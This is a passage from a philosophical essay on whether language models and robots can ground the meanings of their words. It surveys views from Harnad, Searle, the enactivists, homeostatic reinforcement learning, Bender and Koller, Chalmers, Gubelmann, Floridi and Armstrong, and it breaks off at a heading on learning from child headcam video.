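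In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Grindrod (2024) argues that chatbots' words have meaning because they depend on an existing linguistic system, whatever the model's inner workings. On this view, "Canberra" refers to Canberra in a chatbot's answer because the word belongs to English and the model takes part in using it. This is a plausible account of how the words get their meaning, but the symbol grounding problem is whether they mean anything to the machine, and a model could produce meaningful English that means nothing to it.

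### Is the connection the model's own?

Harnad responded to the abstract of the 2023 preprint in the Skywritings post in which he denied that language models have any grounded words. He wrote that grounding "cannot be indirect all the way down". The causal relation that matters to him is the ability to recognise and handle the things that words refer to.

Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that people also rely on indirect connections. Hardly anyone has been near enriched uranium, but people can still think about it because a chain of testimony connects them to scientists who have worked with it. A language model that learned the word from text adds one more link to the chain. The model's dependence on people explains how its states came to be about uranium, and does not show that they are about nothing.

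The uranium example shows only that a person can refer to something without direct contact, which Harnad already accepts. The person who reads about uranium has handled other metals and felt other heavy or hot things, whereas a language model has handled nothing. Coelho Mollo and Millière now acknowledge that a model's "complete dependence" on human intermediaries is a substantial difference from the biological case. However, Harnad's image of a merry-go-round does not quite fit their proposal. A dictionary's definitions lead only to other definitions, but the chain behind a model's training text ends at things in the world, outside the model. Harnad thinks the chain must end within the learner's own experience, and the regress argument alone does not establish this.

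It is also unclear how much information survives such a chain. Williams notes that people constantly use words when the things they name are absent, since they talk about the past, the future and things that never existed. The word "coconut" is therefore a poor sign that a coconut is nearby. That may not be a problem, because people who know coconuts usually describe them as hard, round and edible, so text can carry information about what coconuts are like even if it carries almost none about where they are. This reply works for general facts and for settled ones, such as which city is a capital. It works much less well for current facts, such as where a cup is on a table, which a robot needs to know to pick the cup up.

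Florin Cojocariu's *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?* (2023) attacks the selection condition instead, by comparing a language model with a frog. A frog whose detector fires at pellets rather than flies goes hungry, so the world that its states represent is also the world that selects them. A language model's answer is judged by a person against her own beliefs, and the model receives only a number. Cojocariu argues that the model has no contact with the world itself, so its selection depends on hers.

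This objection is partly right. If every rater believed that Sydney was the capital, training would reward "Sydney", and the model would acquire the function of repeating their mistake. But a function can exist even if someone else's judgment established it. A breeder who keeps only the dogs that find birds selects for noses that detect birds. A trained observer would say that the dogs' scent signals are about birds, even though the breeder decided which dogs had succeeded, because the breeder's judgment depended on real birds. Raters give a model a similar standard if they check their facts, but not if they merely prefer confident answers. Relying on raters' judgment therefore doesn't rule out grounding, though it makes grounding depend on how carefully they judge.

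Unlike the model, however, the dog can smell the bird. Cojocariu makes this point separately by distinguishing causal ancestry from causal coupling. When the fly leaves, the frog's detector stops responding. Past fires are among the causes of a language model's weights, but no fire affects its states now. He imagines settlers who take a language model to Mars, where "outside" comes to mean a lethal near-vacuum and gravity is 0.38 of the Earth's. The model still suggests stepping outside for some fresh air, and he expects it to keep doing so until the settlers' writing enters its training data.

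The Mars example exaggerates a little, since the settlers could tell the model where it is and a current chatbot would adjust its advice. Teleosemantics also allows for representations that have become wrong. A frog in a pond full of pellets would go on snapping, and its detector would still mean what it meant before. The example does show that a language model needs someone to tell it about its surroundings, which is an objection to treating its grounding as equal to a frog's. But its states could still be about something, just as a map of Earth is still about Earth on Mars. Cojocariu calls the model such a map, but a map gets its meaning from the people who read it. It is harder to say whether the model's states get their meaning in some other way, and Coelho Mollo and Millière have only selection to support the claim that they do.

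Most of the objection no longer applies to a robot that learns from the results of its own movements. The robot's internal state for a cup changes when someone moves the cup, and training keeps the states that led its hand to the cup. People still decide what counts as success, and a reader of the 2026 commentary asks how this robot differs from an ordinary controller such as a car's cruise control, which engineers also adjust until it works. On the teleosemantic account, they differ in degree. The controller's internal state may represent speed in the minimal sense in which a neuron represents an edge, though neither the controller nor the neuron understands anything.

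Cojocariu would not accept this extension. He holds that teleosemantics gets its force from the purposes of organisms that risk death when they get things wrong. This requirement is stronger than the selection condition, and it excludes much that seems meaningful, since people learn the rules of chess from mistakes that never put them in danger.

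## The view that only a system with needs of its own can mean anything

Cojocariu's requirement that a system have something to lose belongs to a wider sceptical tradition. These sceptics can accept that networks find categories in camera images, and even that training gives internal states a function, but still deny that anything has meaning for the network. Their oldest argument is Searle's reply to critics who proposed putting the Chinese Room inside a robot.

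### The man inside the robot

Critics of Searle's Chinese room argument, whom he places at Yale, imagined a computer inside a robot that had a television camera, arms and legs and could walk about, hammer nails, eat and drink. They thought this robot would understand, even if a program that only answers questions does not. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* connects this reply with the idea that symbols get their meaning from an agent's causal relations with the things they apply to.

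Searle first responds that the reply abandons the claim he was attacking, because it adds causal relations with the world to the program. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Chinese symbols arrive as before, and he matches their shapes by the same English rules. Unknown to him, some of the symbols come from the camera, and some of those he hands back move the robot's arms and legs. He is the robot's homunculus, or little man in the head, but he doesn't know what is going on, and he neither sees a hamburger nor intends any movement.

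If the robot ran on a deep network, the man in Searle's Chinese room would do its arithmetic by hand. He could not learn from the arithmetic that there was a cup on the table, and adding sensors would only give him more pages of it to work through. Searle also considered a program that copied the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. He imagined a man doing the same job by opening and closing valves in a vast system of water pipes, and thought it absurd that the man and the pipes together might understand Chinese.

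Searle's answer assumes that if the robot's states meant anything, the man doing the sums would know what they meant. This assumption was already the weak point of his argument about the room, and it is weaker for the robot, because the man can memorise a rulebook but not a camera or an arm. The answer is also a weak objection to Coelho Mollo and Millière, who ask only whether a state is about a cup. Some of Searle's own brain states are about hamburgers, even though no single neuron in his brain knows what a hamburger is. His answer does show that connecting a camera to a program gives no one inside the robot the kind of understanding that Searle has of English.

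Searle thought that machines can think, since he regarded people as machines. He agreed that if a robot behaved just like a person, we would find it irresistible to credit it with mental states, until we learned that a man inside was matching symbols. We would then see it as "an ingenious mechanical dummy". He said we credit dogs with mental states partly because their behaviour makes sense and partly because they have eyes, noses and skin much like ours. He concluded that understanding depends on the causal powers of brains, but allowed that other chemistry might have the same powers, just as something other than chlorophyll might carry out photosynthesis. He never said which powers these are, so we can't use his argument to tell whether a particular robot has them.

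### Why sugar matters to a bacterium

Enactivism, an approach in cognitive science that explains minds through the activity of living bodies, suggests that the missing power may lie in an organism's need to keep itself going. *The Problem of Meaning* (Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese, 2022) explains the argument through two properties, autonomy and adaptivity.

A system is autonomous if each of its processes depends on at least one of the others and helps keep at least one of the others running. In a cell, for example, the membrane keeps the chemicals together, and their reactions rebuild the membrane. This arrangement is precarious because the processes break down if they stop supporting one another.

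The philosopher Ezequiel Di Paolo added the idea of adaptivity. An adaptive system can detect that it is drifting towards the limits of what it can survive, and can change its behaviour before it reaches them. Bacteria, for example, swim towards chemicals they can use as fuel and away from chemicals that block their metabolism. Sugar is food only for a body that runs on it, so the difference between good and bad comes from the bacterium's own organisation, not from an observer. If a bacterium swam towards a useless chemical because its sensors could not distinguish that chemical from sugar, it would be making a mistake by its own standard, since it would get no fuel.

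The philosopher Hans Jonas had earlier described life as "needful freedom", meaning that an organism maintains itself, but only by constantly getting what it needs from outside. Di Paolo and the philosopher Evan Thompson developed the idea into an account of how minds grow out of life. A robot that picks up cups doesn't need them in this way. Its motors, battery and program are the same after it drops a cup as after it lifts one, so the cup matters to its owner but not to the robot.

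The argument has one advantage over teleosemantics. Swampman, the accidental duplicate of a person, has no history of selection, but he would starve without food, so things would be good or bad for him from his first minute. An organism can be hungry without any history, but Kiverstein and colleagues also give its history a large part in what its surroundings mean to it.

The argument may not answer Harnad's question. Kiverstein and colleagues use "meaning" and "relevance" interchangeably, and they want to work out how to build agents that are the source of their own values, needs and goals. Harnad wanted to know what connects the word "horse" with horses. Sugar can be relevant to a bacterium that has no internal state about sugar, and an astronomer can think about a galaxy that will never affect anyone's survival. A system's needs could therefore explain why anything matters to it without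 explaining what its states are about.

### Froese and Taguchi's argument

Froese and Taguchi (2019), in *The Problem of Meaning in AI and Robotics*, doubt that deep networks or robots that learn "fundamentally address the problem". They agree with enactivists that things are meaningful to living beings because those beings have a precarious existence, but they think enactivism also falls short. If the universe is deterministic, each physical state fixes the next, so a complete explanation of behaviour never has to mention what anything means to anyone, and meaning makes no difference to what happens.

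Froese and Taguchi use this reasoning against two common strategies. One adds representations between a system and its surroundings, such as a network's vector that is said to represent a cup. The other, which many enactivists prefer, identifies the mind with the combined dynamics of brain, body and world. They argue that meaning has no effect under either strategy, because the physical process would run the same way without it. They also question whether Jonas could be right that an organism's existence is its own doing if the past determined everything it does. They propose giving up determinism for living things, so that what an organism cares about can affect what it does.

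In their published replies to the journal's reviewers, Froese and Taguchi propose an experiment in which an organism has to pass through one of two identical slits in a wall. They predict that no amount of knowledge would let anyone forecast its choice on every trial. A perfect record of forecasts would refute this prediction, but a failure to forecast would do little to support it, because ordinary ignorance of the organism's inner workings would produce the same result.

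One reviewer imagined an artificial agent that makes its decisions by a quantum process and still has no grasp of what it is doing. Froese and Taguchi agreed that indeterminacy is not enough for meaning, but insisted that it is necessary. The reviewer also suggested that someone might know why they were acting even if they could not have acted otherwise. Froese and Taguchi replied that this would not be action, but something more like being carried along by waves while swimming.

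This part of their case would apply equally to people in a deterministic universe, so it does not separate robots from animals. It also assumes that physical causes and meanings compete as explanations. On a teleosemantic account they don't, because what a state carries information about explains why learning or evolution kept the state. A person's hand moves towards a cup because certain neurons fire, and those neurons are connected as they are because the connections helped the person find things such as cups. Froese and Taguchi could answer that meaning then affects only how the system came about, but that is still an effect, and meaning can have it in trained networks too. Their objection to deep networks therefore rests mainly on the enactive argument about needs, which does not depend on their view of physics.

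### Life, stakes and experience

Sceptics often run together three different claims about what meaning requires.

Hooijmans, in *Robotics, biological grounding and the Fregean tradition*, asks which features of living things a robot would have to copy, and concludes that cognition itself seems to require copying biological features in full. *Can computers create meaning* (*Critical Inquiry*, 2019) disagrees, accepting that meaning began with living things but arguing that artificial cognition can develop out of the signs and meanings biology produced.

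The enactive argument gives less support to the claim about life than it may seem to, because it concerns systems that produce and maintain themselves under threat of breaking down, and it doesn't require them to be made of cells. Kiverstein and colleagues say only that engineers have found such systems difficult to build. Some enactivists have therefore turned to robots with something like habits, patterns of behaviour that persist because the robot keeps repeating them. But a habit can die out without damaging the robot, so its loss isn't obviously bad for the robot.

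A system has stakes if things can go better or worse for the system itself. This is the part of the enactive argument that counts most directly against today's robots. But defining stakes as the individual's own survival is too narrow. A worker honeybee usually dies after stinging a large animal in defence of its hive, yet its detection of the intruder is still about the intruder. Froese and Taguchi acknowledge that enactivists still have to explain norms that have nothing to do with avoiding death, which are common in human language and include the rules for using the word "Tuesday".

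Searle's thought experiment owes much of its force to the claim that meaning requires experience, since it concerns what the man in the robot is aware of understanding. A bacterium is alive and has something at stake, but few people think it has experiences, so anyone who takes it as a model of meaning cannot also insist on experience. The reverse case, a conscious being that nothing could harm, is harder to imagine but does not seem contradictory. If such a being looked at the stars and wondered how far away they were, its thoughts would surely be about the stars.

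### Who sets an animal's goals?

Enactivists object that designers set a robot's goals from outside. Critics answer that evolution did the same to animals, as they do in the dispute over Taddeo and Floridi's condition. If selection is enough to give a state a function, training can create functions in something that isn't alive.

The two sides mean different things by "outside". The critics are referring to where a goal came from, and in that respect animals and robots are much alike. Enactivists are referring to what happens when the system fails to reach the goal. A hare that stops eating dies, wherever its appetite came from. A robot arm that stops lifting cups isn't damaged by the failure, though its owner may replace it, and its network's weights change only if engineers run a training algorithm on the results.

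That reply gives engineers a goal. They could build a machine whose ability to keep working depends on what it does, and the machine would have something at stake even though people had designed it.

### Robots that regulate their own condition

In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed building robots with needs of their own. They observed that AI researchers often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals without asking "whose goals?", and argued that an intelligent agent's overall goal should be to preserve itself. They based this on homeostasis, the process by which a body keeps quantities such as temperature within the range it can survive. According to Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level*, they expected that a robot able to sense threats to its existence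 would have to develop feelings to guide its behaviour. They called the result an "artificial equivalent of feeling". Their proposal therefore connects the claim about stakes with the claim about experience.

A related method takes the reward in reinforcement learning from the state of the agent's body. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, describe an agent with internal quantities *h*₁, *h*₂ and so on, such as water and energy, each of which has a healthy level *h*\*. The agent's drive is its distance from health. In the simplest version,

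$$d(H)=\sqrt{\sum_i (h_i^*-h_i)^2}$$

and the reward for any event is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

$$r=d(H_t)-d(H_{t+1})$$

Suppose an agent is 3 units short of water and 4 units short of food. Its drive is 5. Drinking 3 units of water reduces the drive to 4, for a reward of 1. An agent that lacked only the water would get a reward of 3 from the same drink. If the first agent then drank 3 more units, it would have too much water, and its drive would return to 5, for a reward of −1. So the value of water depends on the condition of the agent that drinks it. An agent also cannot gain reward overall by starving itself and then eating. It loses as much reward while getting hungry as it gains by eating, and because the method counts later rewards for slightly less, the total is negative.

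Agents trained this way learn to prepare for disturbances. Yoshida and colleagues describe a simulated animal that heard a bell before its surroundings turned cold. It learned to shiver when the bell rang, so its temperature rose in advance and the cold affected it less. This is closer to grounding than merely having a need, because the agent used the bell as a sign of cold and would have fared worse if it had reacted to the wrong sound.

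*Unexpected Capability of Homeostasis for Open-ended Learning* reports that an agent trained only to keep its internal state steady learned to find food and water, fight enemies and build shelters in Crafter, a game world in which players gather resources to survive. *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024) reports that a plain reward for capturing food did not lead to self-regulation. This is unsurprising, since such a reward is the same whether the agent is hungry or full.

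These simulated agents have needs only in a thin sense. Designers chose the quantities, their healthy levels and the formula for drive, and "water" is a number that the program increases. The robot in *Human-Robot Mutual Learning through Affective-Linguistic Interaction and Differential Outcomes Training* (2024) has a physical body but the same kind of needs. Its program tracks values for thirst, hunger and curiosity. When one becomes urgent, the robot utters a two-syllable sound, and a person has to work out whether to offer a drink, a cookie or a teddy bear. If the person chooses correctly, the robot makes a gesture specific to that object. The sounds come to work as requests, and unlike the colour words of Steels's robots they connect with something the robot is meant to need. But the thirst is a variable in the program, and the robot's motors do not need water.

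*Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot* (Qian, Wan and colleagues, 2026) deals with a physical need. The motors of a four-legged robot heat up under heavy loads, and if they get too hot, a protective mechanism can cut in and end the task. The researchers gave the robot's control network the motor temperatures and rewarded it for keeping them within limits. A wrong internal state about temperature could stop the robot from walking. But the engineers were the ones who wanted longer walks, and overheating matters to them as a flat tyre matters to a driver.

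Man, Damasio and Neven (2022), in *Need is All You Need*, criticised earlier designs on these grounds. Designers had programmed the systems to keep arbitrary values within a range and called the values homeostatic, but the systems' operation was never at risk. Man and colleagues wanted a network whose ability to learn depended on what it recognised. Theirs sorted pictures of handwritten digits. The digits 5 to 9 could raise its learning rate (how much each example changes its weights), and 0 to 4 could lower it.

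At regular intervals, for instance every 100 pictures, the algorithm either "ingested" the current digit or rejected it. To decide, it trained briefly on recent pictures at both the altered and the existing learning rate, and accepted the digit if the altered rate gave better accuracy. The researchers kept swapping the labels of two randomly chosen digits, so that every picture of a 0 might now count as a 9. With no swaps, an ordinary network with a fixed learning rate was slightly more accurate. With a swap every 100 pictures, the ordinary network's accuracy fell almost to the level of guessing, while the self-regulating network kept improving.

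Man and colleagues attribute this to the network's having "skin in the game", because misreading a digit could damage its ability to learn. Their published pseudocode doesn't support this explanation, because it changes the learning rate according to the digit the network predicts, not the digit in the picture. If the network mistakes a 2 for a 7, the algorithm tries a higher rate where it would otherwise have tried a lower one, and adopts it only if it improves accuracy. The mistake therefore carries no penalty of its own, and the benefit could come simply from adjusting the learning rate by trial and error. They also note that they did not compare their method with Adam, a standard algorithm for adjusting learning rates.

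*Emergence of Implicit World Models from Mortal Agents* (Horibe and Yoshida, 2024) proposes a more ambitious "mortal agent", which would derive all its other goals, including curiosity, from the need to stay alive. Horibe and Yoshida say that no one has yet made artificial agents whose goals are completely their own. This is a judgment from within the field, since Yoshida has also worked on homeostatic learning.

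### What an experiment could settle

Of the claims about life, stakes and experience, only the one about stakes can readily be tested by experiment. Researchers could train two identical robots on the same tasks and words, but make only one robot's power and temperature depend on what it picked up. If only that robot formed a category for things that recharge it, or if it used its words more reliably than the other when its surroundings changed, stakes would have affected what its states carry information about. None of the experiments on self-regulation made this comparison.

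Even then, the result would show only whether stakes help a system form useful categories. It would leave open whether a system without stakes can mean anything. Suppose both robots learned the same categories and used them equally well. An enactivist could still say that neither robot's word "cup" meant anything to it, because even the first robot had nothing at stake, or not enough. A defender of teleosemantics would agree about what the robots did but say that both words had meaning, because the two sides define meaning differently.

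The claim that only living things can mean anything is hard to test. To refute it, someone would have to produce a non-living system that means something, and both sides would have to agree beforehand on how to tell. Testing for experience is even harder. A robot that slowed down whenever its motors got hot would be doing what its training rewarded, so its behavior wouldn't show whether it felt the heat.

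## The view that meaning does not require sensors

Several philosophers and cognitive scientists think that text alone could be enough to give a robot's words meaning, whereas enactivists think that the robot needs more than sensors. The arguments for text alone differ, but most start with an objection to the same thought experiment.

### An octopus on the telegraph line

The computational linguists Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, imagine two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands linked by an underwater telegraph cable. An octopus that knows no English but is very good at detecting patterns taps the cable and learns to predict B's replies. It then cuts the cable and answers A itself, which goes well for small talk. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus can only reply "Cool idea, great job!", which B often said when A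 mentioned ropes and nails. Finally, a bear chases A, who has only a couple of sticks and asks how to make a weapon, and the octopus has no idea what she means.

Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between linguistic form, such as marks or sounds, and something outside language, chiefly what the speaker intends to communicate. The cable carries only form, so they conclude that the octopus could not learn this relation from it. Harnad had argued much the same about the Chinese dictionary. Searle granted that the man in his room gives perfect answers, but Bender and Koller predicted that a system trained only on form would eventually give answers that showed it did not understand.

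Bender and Koller tested their prediction on GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Asked about the bear, it suggested punching the animal with a stick and then running to the store. Its five attempts to complete "Three plus five equals" gave seven, six, ten, five, and a reply with no number. Bender and Koller argued that no model trained purely on text could do such sums, but they were wrong. *Meaning without reference in large language models* (Piantadosi and Hill, 2022) cited language models that solved complex quantitative problems, and today's chatbots give sensible advice about both bears and catapults.

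Bender and Koller had also argued that an octopus that hadn't learned meaning would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies, because people always find new things to talk about. Language models now reply sensibly to messages that no one has written before, so either they have learned something about meaning or sensible replies don't require it. Bender and Koller chose the second option for translation, arguing that if a system trained only on form came to translate accurately, this would show that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. If they always answered in this way, no success in conversation could refute their position.

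Chatbots' successes are also not a clean test of Bender and Koller's claim, which covered only systems trained solely to predict text. Most chatbots have had further training on people's judgments of their answers, and Bender and Koller accepted that other data could supply some meaning. They also thought it absurd to expect a model that had seen all the Java code on GitHub, but never the result of running it, to execute a program. But colleagues pointed out that such code contains tests listing inputs with their correct outputs. Bender and Koller conceded that these would provide partial grounding, but only to a learner equipped to recognise them as tests.

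The octopus may fail to help with the bear only because it has overheard the wrong conversations. In *Pragmatic Norms Are All You Need*, Gubelmann (2024) adds two more islanders, C and D, who are experts at fighting off bears with sticks and talk about nothing else. An octopus that had listened to them for long enough could help A without ever having seen a stick. Gubelmann also borrows the point that most people would give useless advice in this emergency, yet no one concludes that they don't understand English. The bear example therefore tests knowledge of bears more than knowledge of meaning.

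One of the predicted failures remains. The octopus could not pick out a coconut from among several objects, and a model that receives only text can't attempt the task. Adding a camera lets the model try, but also gives it the kind of data Bender and Koller said was missing. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), about half of the language researchers in a 2022 survey agreed that a model trained on text alone could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

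### Chalmers: thought without senses

In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, Chalmers (2024) considers the argument that language models lack genuine thought because they lack senses and genuine thought requires them. He disputes the claim that thought requires senses by describing a "pure thinker", a being that thinks but has never had any senses or even mental imagery. Such a being might still judge that one plus one is two and go on to prove that there are infinitely many primes. In the eleventh century, Avicenna had imagined a man created floating in the air, with his eyes covered and his limbs apart, who would still be sure that he existed. Unlike the pure thinker, this man could see if someone uncovered his eyes.

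Chalmers argues that if we can coherently conceive of a being that thinks but has no senses, such a being is possible unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise. He considers several possible reasons. Psychologists have found that some human concepts, such as "red", depend on sensory representations, and philosophers have argued that thinking about water requires a connection to actual water. In each case, he replies that the evidence supports a claim about only some thoughts. Even if every human concept depended on the senses, the concepts of other kinds of thinker might not.

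He accepts that a pure thinker's thoughts would be limited. It could think about numbers, logic, causes and itself, and speculate that something outside it causes its thoughts. It could not fully grasp "red", "loud" or "dancing", and it would have at most a mathematical idea of space. It also could not think about Barack Obama in particular, because it would have no connection to him.

Giving the thinker text as its only input and output removes some of these limits. If it receives sentences about Obama, it can think about him, because Obama is part of what causes people to use his name. Its grasp of "red" would still be partial, like that of Mary, a scientist in a thought experiment who knows all the physical facts about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room.

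This is a good reply to the claim that thought requires senses. Chalmers claims no more than that, and he does not argue that language models think. The pure thinker does less to answer Harnad, who asked where the content of a system's states comes from. Chalmers imagines pure thinkers as conscious, and imagining a conscious being proving a theorem already assumes that its thoughts are about numbers.

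The answer to Harnad is in Chalmers's account of how particular concepts get their content. On this account, logical and mathematical concepts get theirs mostly from their role in the thinker's reasoning. Names and words like "water" get theirs partly through a linguistic community, much as people can think about uranium because others have told them about it.

But a tape recorder also plays back words with a long history of use, without referring to anything itself. Chalmers says only that a language model's words could get their reference from the community if the model can refer at all. In *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, Rhee (2026) tries to fill this gap by looking at what training does inside a model. A model can tell Paris in France from Paris in Texas because training has turned the ways people talk about each city into stable numerical relations that affect its output. Rhee concludes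 that language models may have a derivative kind of reference, which depends on people's dealings with the world. Rhee's account explains what a model has that a tape recorder lacks, though Harnad would object to the word "derivative".

Chalmers also doubts that senses improve thinking very much in these systems. The text-only version of GPT-4 did about as well on standardised exams as the version that could also process images. The exams were written, so this is weak evidence about tasks such as finding a cup. He also points out that an image file is a string of digits, which a language model could process as text. If it did so almost as well as an image model, it would be hard to explain why only the image model was sensing anything. Chalmers tentatively suggests that the text model might be sensing too. If so, the information that reaches a machine matters, and not whether engineers call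 the channel a sensor.

### Piantadosi and Hill: meaning as a place among other concepts

Piantadosi and Hill argue that words do not get their meaning from reference. People understand "perpetual motion machine" and "aphid-sized accordion", which refer to nothing. They also understand "postage stamp", which is, roughly, whatever you pay for and attach to a letter to have it delivered. This understanding does not depend on appearance, since a stamp could be made of clear glass, be too small to see or be larger than a house. Knowing what a stamp is for lets people recognise new kinds of stamp.

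On this view, called conceptual role theory, a concept's meaning lies mainly in its relations to other concepts. Most people who know the equation *f* = *ma* can't say what force or mass ultimately is, but they know how force, mass and acceleration are related, and the equation means something to them. Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one optional part of a concept's role, important for some words and not for others. On their account, the octopus knows part of what "coconut" means but not other parts, such as what coconuts look like. They compare the octopus to people who used the word "water" before anyone knew that water is H₂O.

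They think text can teach these relations because people's concepts shaped the text, much as astronomers can study gravity by measuring the moon's motion, which gravity shapes. They also cite a mathematical result that it is sometimes possible to reconstruct the behaviour of a system with many dimensions from a record of just one of them. This makes it risky to rely on intuition about what text can't teach, but it doesn't show that text is rich enough to teach these relations.

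The examples count less against Harnad than Piantadosi and Hill suggest, because he never held that every word needs a referent. Someone who can recognise aphids and accordions can understand "aphid-sized accordion", just as someone who knows horses and stripes can understand "zebra". The postage stamp is a stronger example against him, because stamps share no feature that a detector could find. Yet someone who recognises an unfamiliar stamp by its role must still be able to recognise a letter, a payment or a delivery.

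Conceptual role theory offers an answer to Harnad's question about how symbols could mean something to the system itself, because the relations are inside the system and work without an interpreter. It is close to Winograd's view of SHRDLU and has the same weakness. The relations alone don't settle which things in the world the concepts are about, as swapping `RED` and `GREEN` showed. A large enough set of relations might fit the world in only one way, and *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) reports that researchers can map word vectors from language models onto vectors from vision models. But even if only one fit exists, something would still have to match the concepts to things in the world.

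*On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) traces the disagreement to a distinction the philosopher Gottlob Frege made between reference and sense. "The morning star" and "the evening star" have the same reference, the planet Venus, but differ in sense, which is roughly the way each phrase presents the planet. The octopus has no meaning if meaning is only reference, but a language model may have some if meaning includes sense.

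### Gubelmann: a problem that does not arise

Gubelmann argues that language models have no symbol grounding problem to solve. He traces the problem to the theory that thinking is symbol manipulation, and in particular to Jerry Fodor's version, in which the symbols belong to an unconscious mental language. No one uses these mental symbols in conversation, so it is puzzling how they could mean anything. English words raise no such puzzle, because people use them according to shared norms. For example, saying "This ball is red" commits a speaker to its not being white all over, but saying "This ball is old" does not. In Gubelmann's view, such norms give words their meaning, and text contains enough traces of them for a language model to learn them.

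He concludes that there should be no limit in principle to how well language models use language, and he takes their successes since 2020 as evidence for his view over Bender and Koller's. Those successes are weaker evidence than he suggests, because someone who thinks meaning depends on reference could also expect a model to learn good replies from enough text.

Coelho Mollo and Millière are asking about the vectors inside a model, not its English words, so norms for using words don't settle their question. Gubelmann replies that the problem arises only for symbols, and that a neural network has none unless we have reason to attribute a mental language to it. Fodor attributed one to people because they can produce endlessly many new thoughts and reason systematically. Gubelmann found no solid evidence that language models could do either. His first argument therefore relies on the models'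 successes and his second on their failures. The second becomes weaker as the models reason better, and he accepts that good evidence of an inner symbol system would reopen the question.

A more basic objection is that a state can be about something without being a symbol in a mental language. Neurons that detect edges have no grammar, but one can still ask what makes their firing about edges. Gubelmann therefore answers a question about public language instead of Harnad's question about a system's own states.

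His account also sets a demanding standard for taking part in language. He notes that following a norm, rather than merely acting in line with it, requires being able to decide not to follow it. It is unclear whether a language model can do that.

### Floridi, Jia and Tohmé: borrowed grounding

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) press this objection in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*. A speaker who makes a claim is responsible for it and may have to defend it. They hold that a language model does neither, so people use it within their practices but it doesn't take part in them. They keep Harnad's question and conclude that language models "circumvent" the problem instead of solving it. People connected words with things by perceiving and handling the things and by holding one another to account for what they said, and a language model learns patterns in the resulting text.

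To state when this works, they compare two sets of claims. For a person in situation *h*, one set contains what a well-informed person could conclude from reliable texts, and the other contains what a reader would take the model's answer to mean. The answer is sound if

$$P_{\text{AI}}(h)\subseteq P_{\text{human}}(h)$$

Suppose the question is what photosynthesis needs, and the texts support light, carbon dioxide and water. The answer "light and carbon dioxide" is incomplete but sound, while "light, carbon dioxide and soil" is unsound because no reliable source supports including soil. Floridi and colleagues define unsound answers like this as hallucinations and think they are unavoidable in systems that borrow their grounding.

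The formula describes the borrowing clearly but does not prove that models have no grounding of their own. The framework assumes, as its diagram shows, that people have a direct link to the world and the model has none. Answers are also checked against human texts, so a true answer that the texts don't support counts as a hallucination.

Floridi and colleagues' argument is least convincing when they extend it to images and robots. They treat a robot's sensor data as more content of the kind that people produce, so that a robot only finds patterns among representations. This is reasonable for photographs that people took and captioned, but no one has described or selected what a robot's camera picks up as the robot crosses a kitchen. If turning light into numbers is the problem, turning it into nerve impulses should be one too. They answer that people have experience, while robots merely process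 data. That returns to the claim that meaning requires experience, which the formula does not support. They leave open whether a much richer connection to the world could one day ground a machine's words.

A robot that gets the word "cup" from a language model also gets a great deal of knowledge about cups, for example that they hold liquids and may break. This knowledge does not determine which objects in front of its camera the word applies to. That depends on a further link between the word and the robot's visual states. If an engineer linked "cup" to the visual state for bowls by mistake, the robot could still say true things about cups but fetch bowls when asked for cups.

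The robot's borrowed knowledge and its own link to cups can therefore fail separately. If training corrects the link whenever the robot fetches the wrong thing, its own interactions with cups help determine what the word applies to, even though most of what it can say about cups is still borrowed. This is consistent with Harnad's account, in which a learner needs direct grounding for only a small share of its words. But a robot without a temperature sensor would have only borrowed knowledge of "hot", and would have to be told which cup was hot.

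### Armstrong: grounding as a matter of degree

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong treats such links as a practical matter. He imagines a detailed encyclopaedia of the world written in Linear A, an ancient script that no one can read. The encyclopaedia is almost useless to us, but a short text in both Linear A and English, like the Rosetta Stone, would let us read all of it. This works only because the encyclopaedia's author knew the same world we do. If a random process had produced the encyclopaedia, any key that turned it into facts about the world would have to contain nearly all of those facts.

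The text provides some evidence about what its words mean, even without a key. Suppose "gavagai" means either "rabbit" or "cooked meal", and "snark" probably means "fur". If the text implies that gavagai nearly always comes with snark, "rabbit" becomes more likely. Patterns among words can therefore support one interpretation over another, but in this example they do so only because we already have a guess about "snark".

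Armstrong then defines when one agent, B, should regard a symbol used by another agent, A, as perfectly grounded. Let *f*ᴀ be the value of A's symbol, as B estimates it, and *f*ʙ the value of B's own matching concept. In simplified form, the condition is

$$P_B(f_A=n\mid h)=P_B(f_B=n\mid h)$$

for every value *n* and everything *h* that B might have observed. If the symbol stands for the number of people in a room, B must always expect A's count to match B's own estimate. Real agents rarely meet this condition. A's count deserves trust when A is in the room, less when A is elsewhere, and perhaps little if the room is dark and contains a very lifelike robot. Armstrong therefore replaces the question of whether A's symbols are grounded with the question of what they are grounded as, and in which situations.

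Armstrong's version gives up Harnad's demand for meaning that needs no interpreter. B judges A's symbols using B's own concepts, and Armstrong accepts that B could be entirely wrong about A's inner workings and still find A's symbols well grounded. But this version can be tested on a robot. An engineer could check whether the robot's "cup" symbol still picks out cups when they are in poor light, upside down, or next to a bowl, and record where it fails.

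In the GPT-3 era, Armstrong also suspected that language models would stay near human ability because imitating text gave them no reason to model the world in more depth than the text's writers did. He acknowledged that reinforcement learning or human ratings, both of which developers now use, could provide such a reason.

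## Do networks find categories in raw sensor data?

Networks trained on photographs and captions can't settle this question, because their categories may come from the people who took and described the pictures. Video from cameras worn by small children is a better test, because no one chose the scenes to illustrate anything.

Most of the experiments use SAYCam, a set of video recordings from three children known as S, A and Y. Each child wore a head camera for an hour or two a week between the ages of about 6 and 32 months. According to *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child* (2020), the recordings total about 500 hours, and people annotated about a quarter of S's recordings by hand.

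### Categories without words

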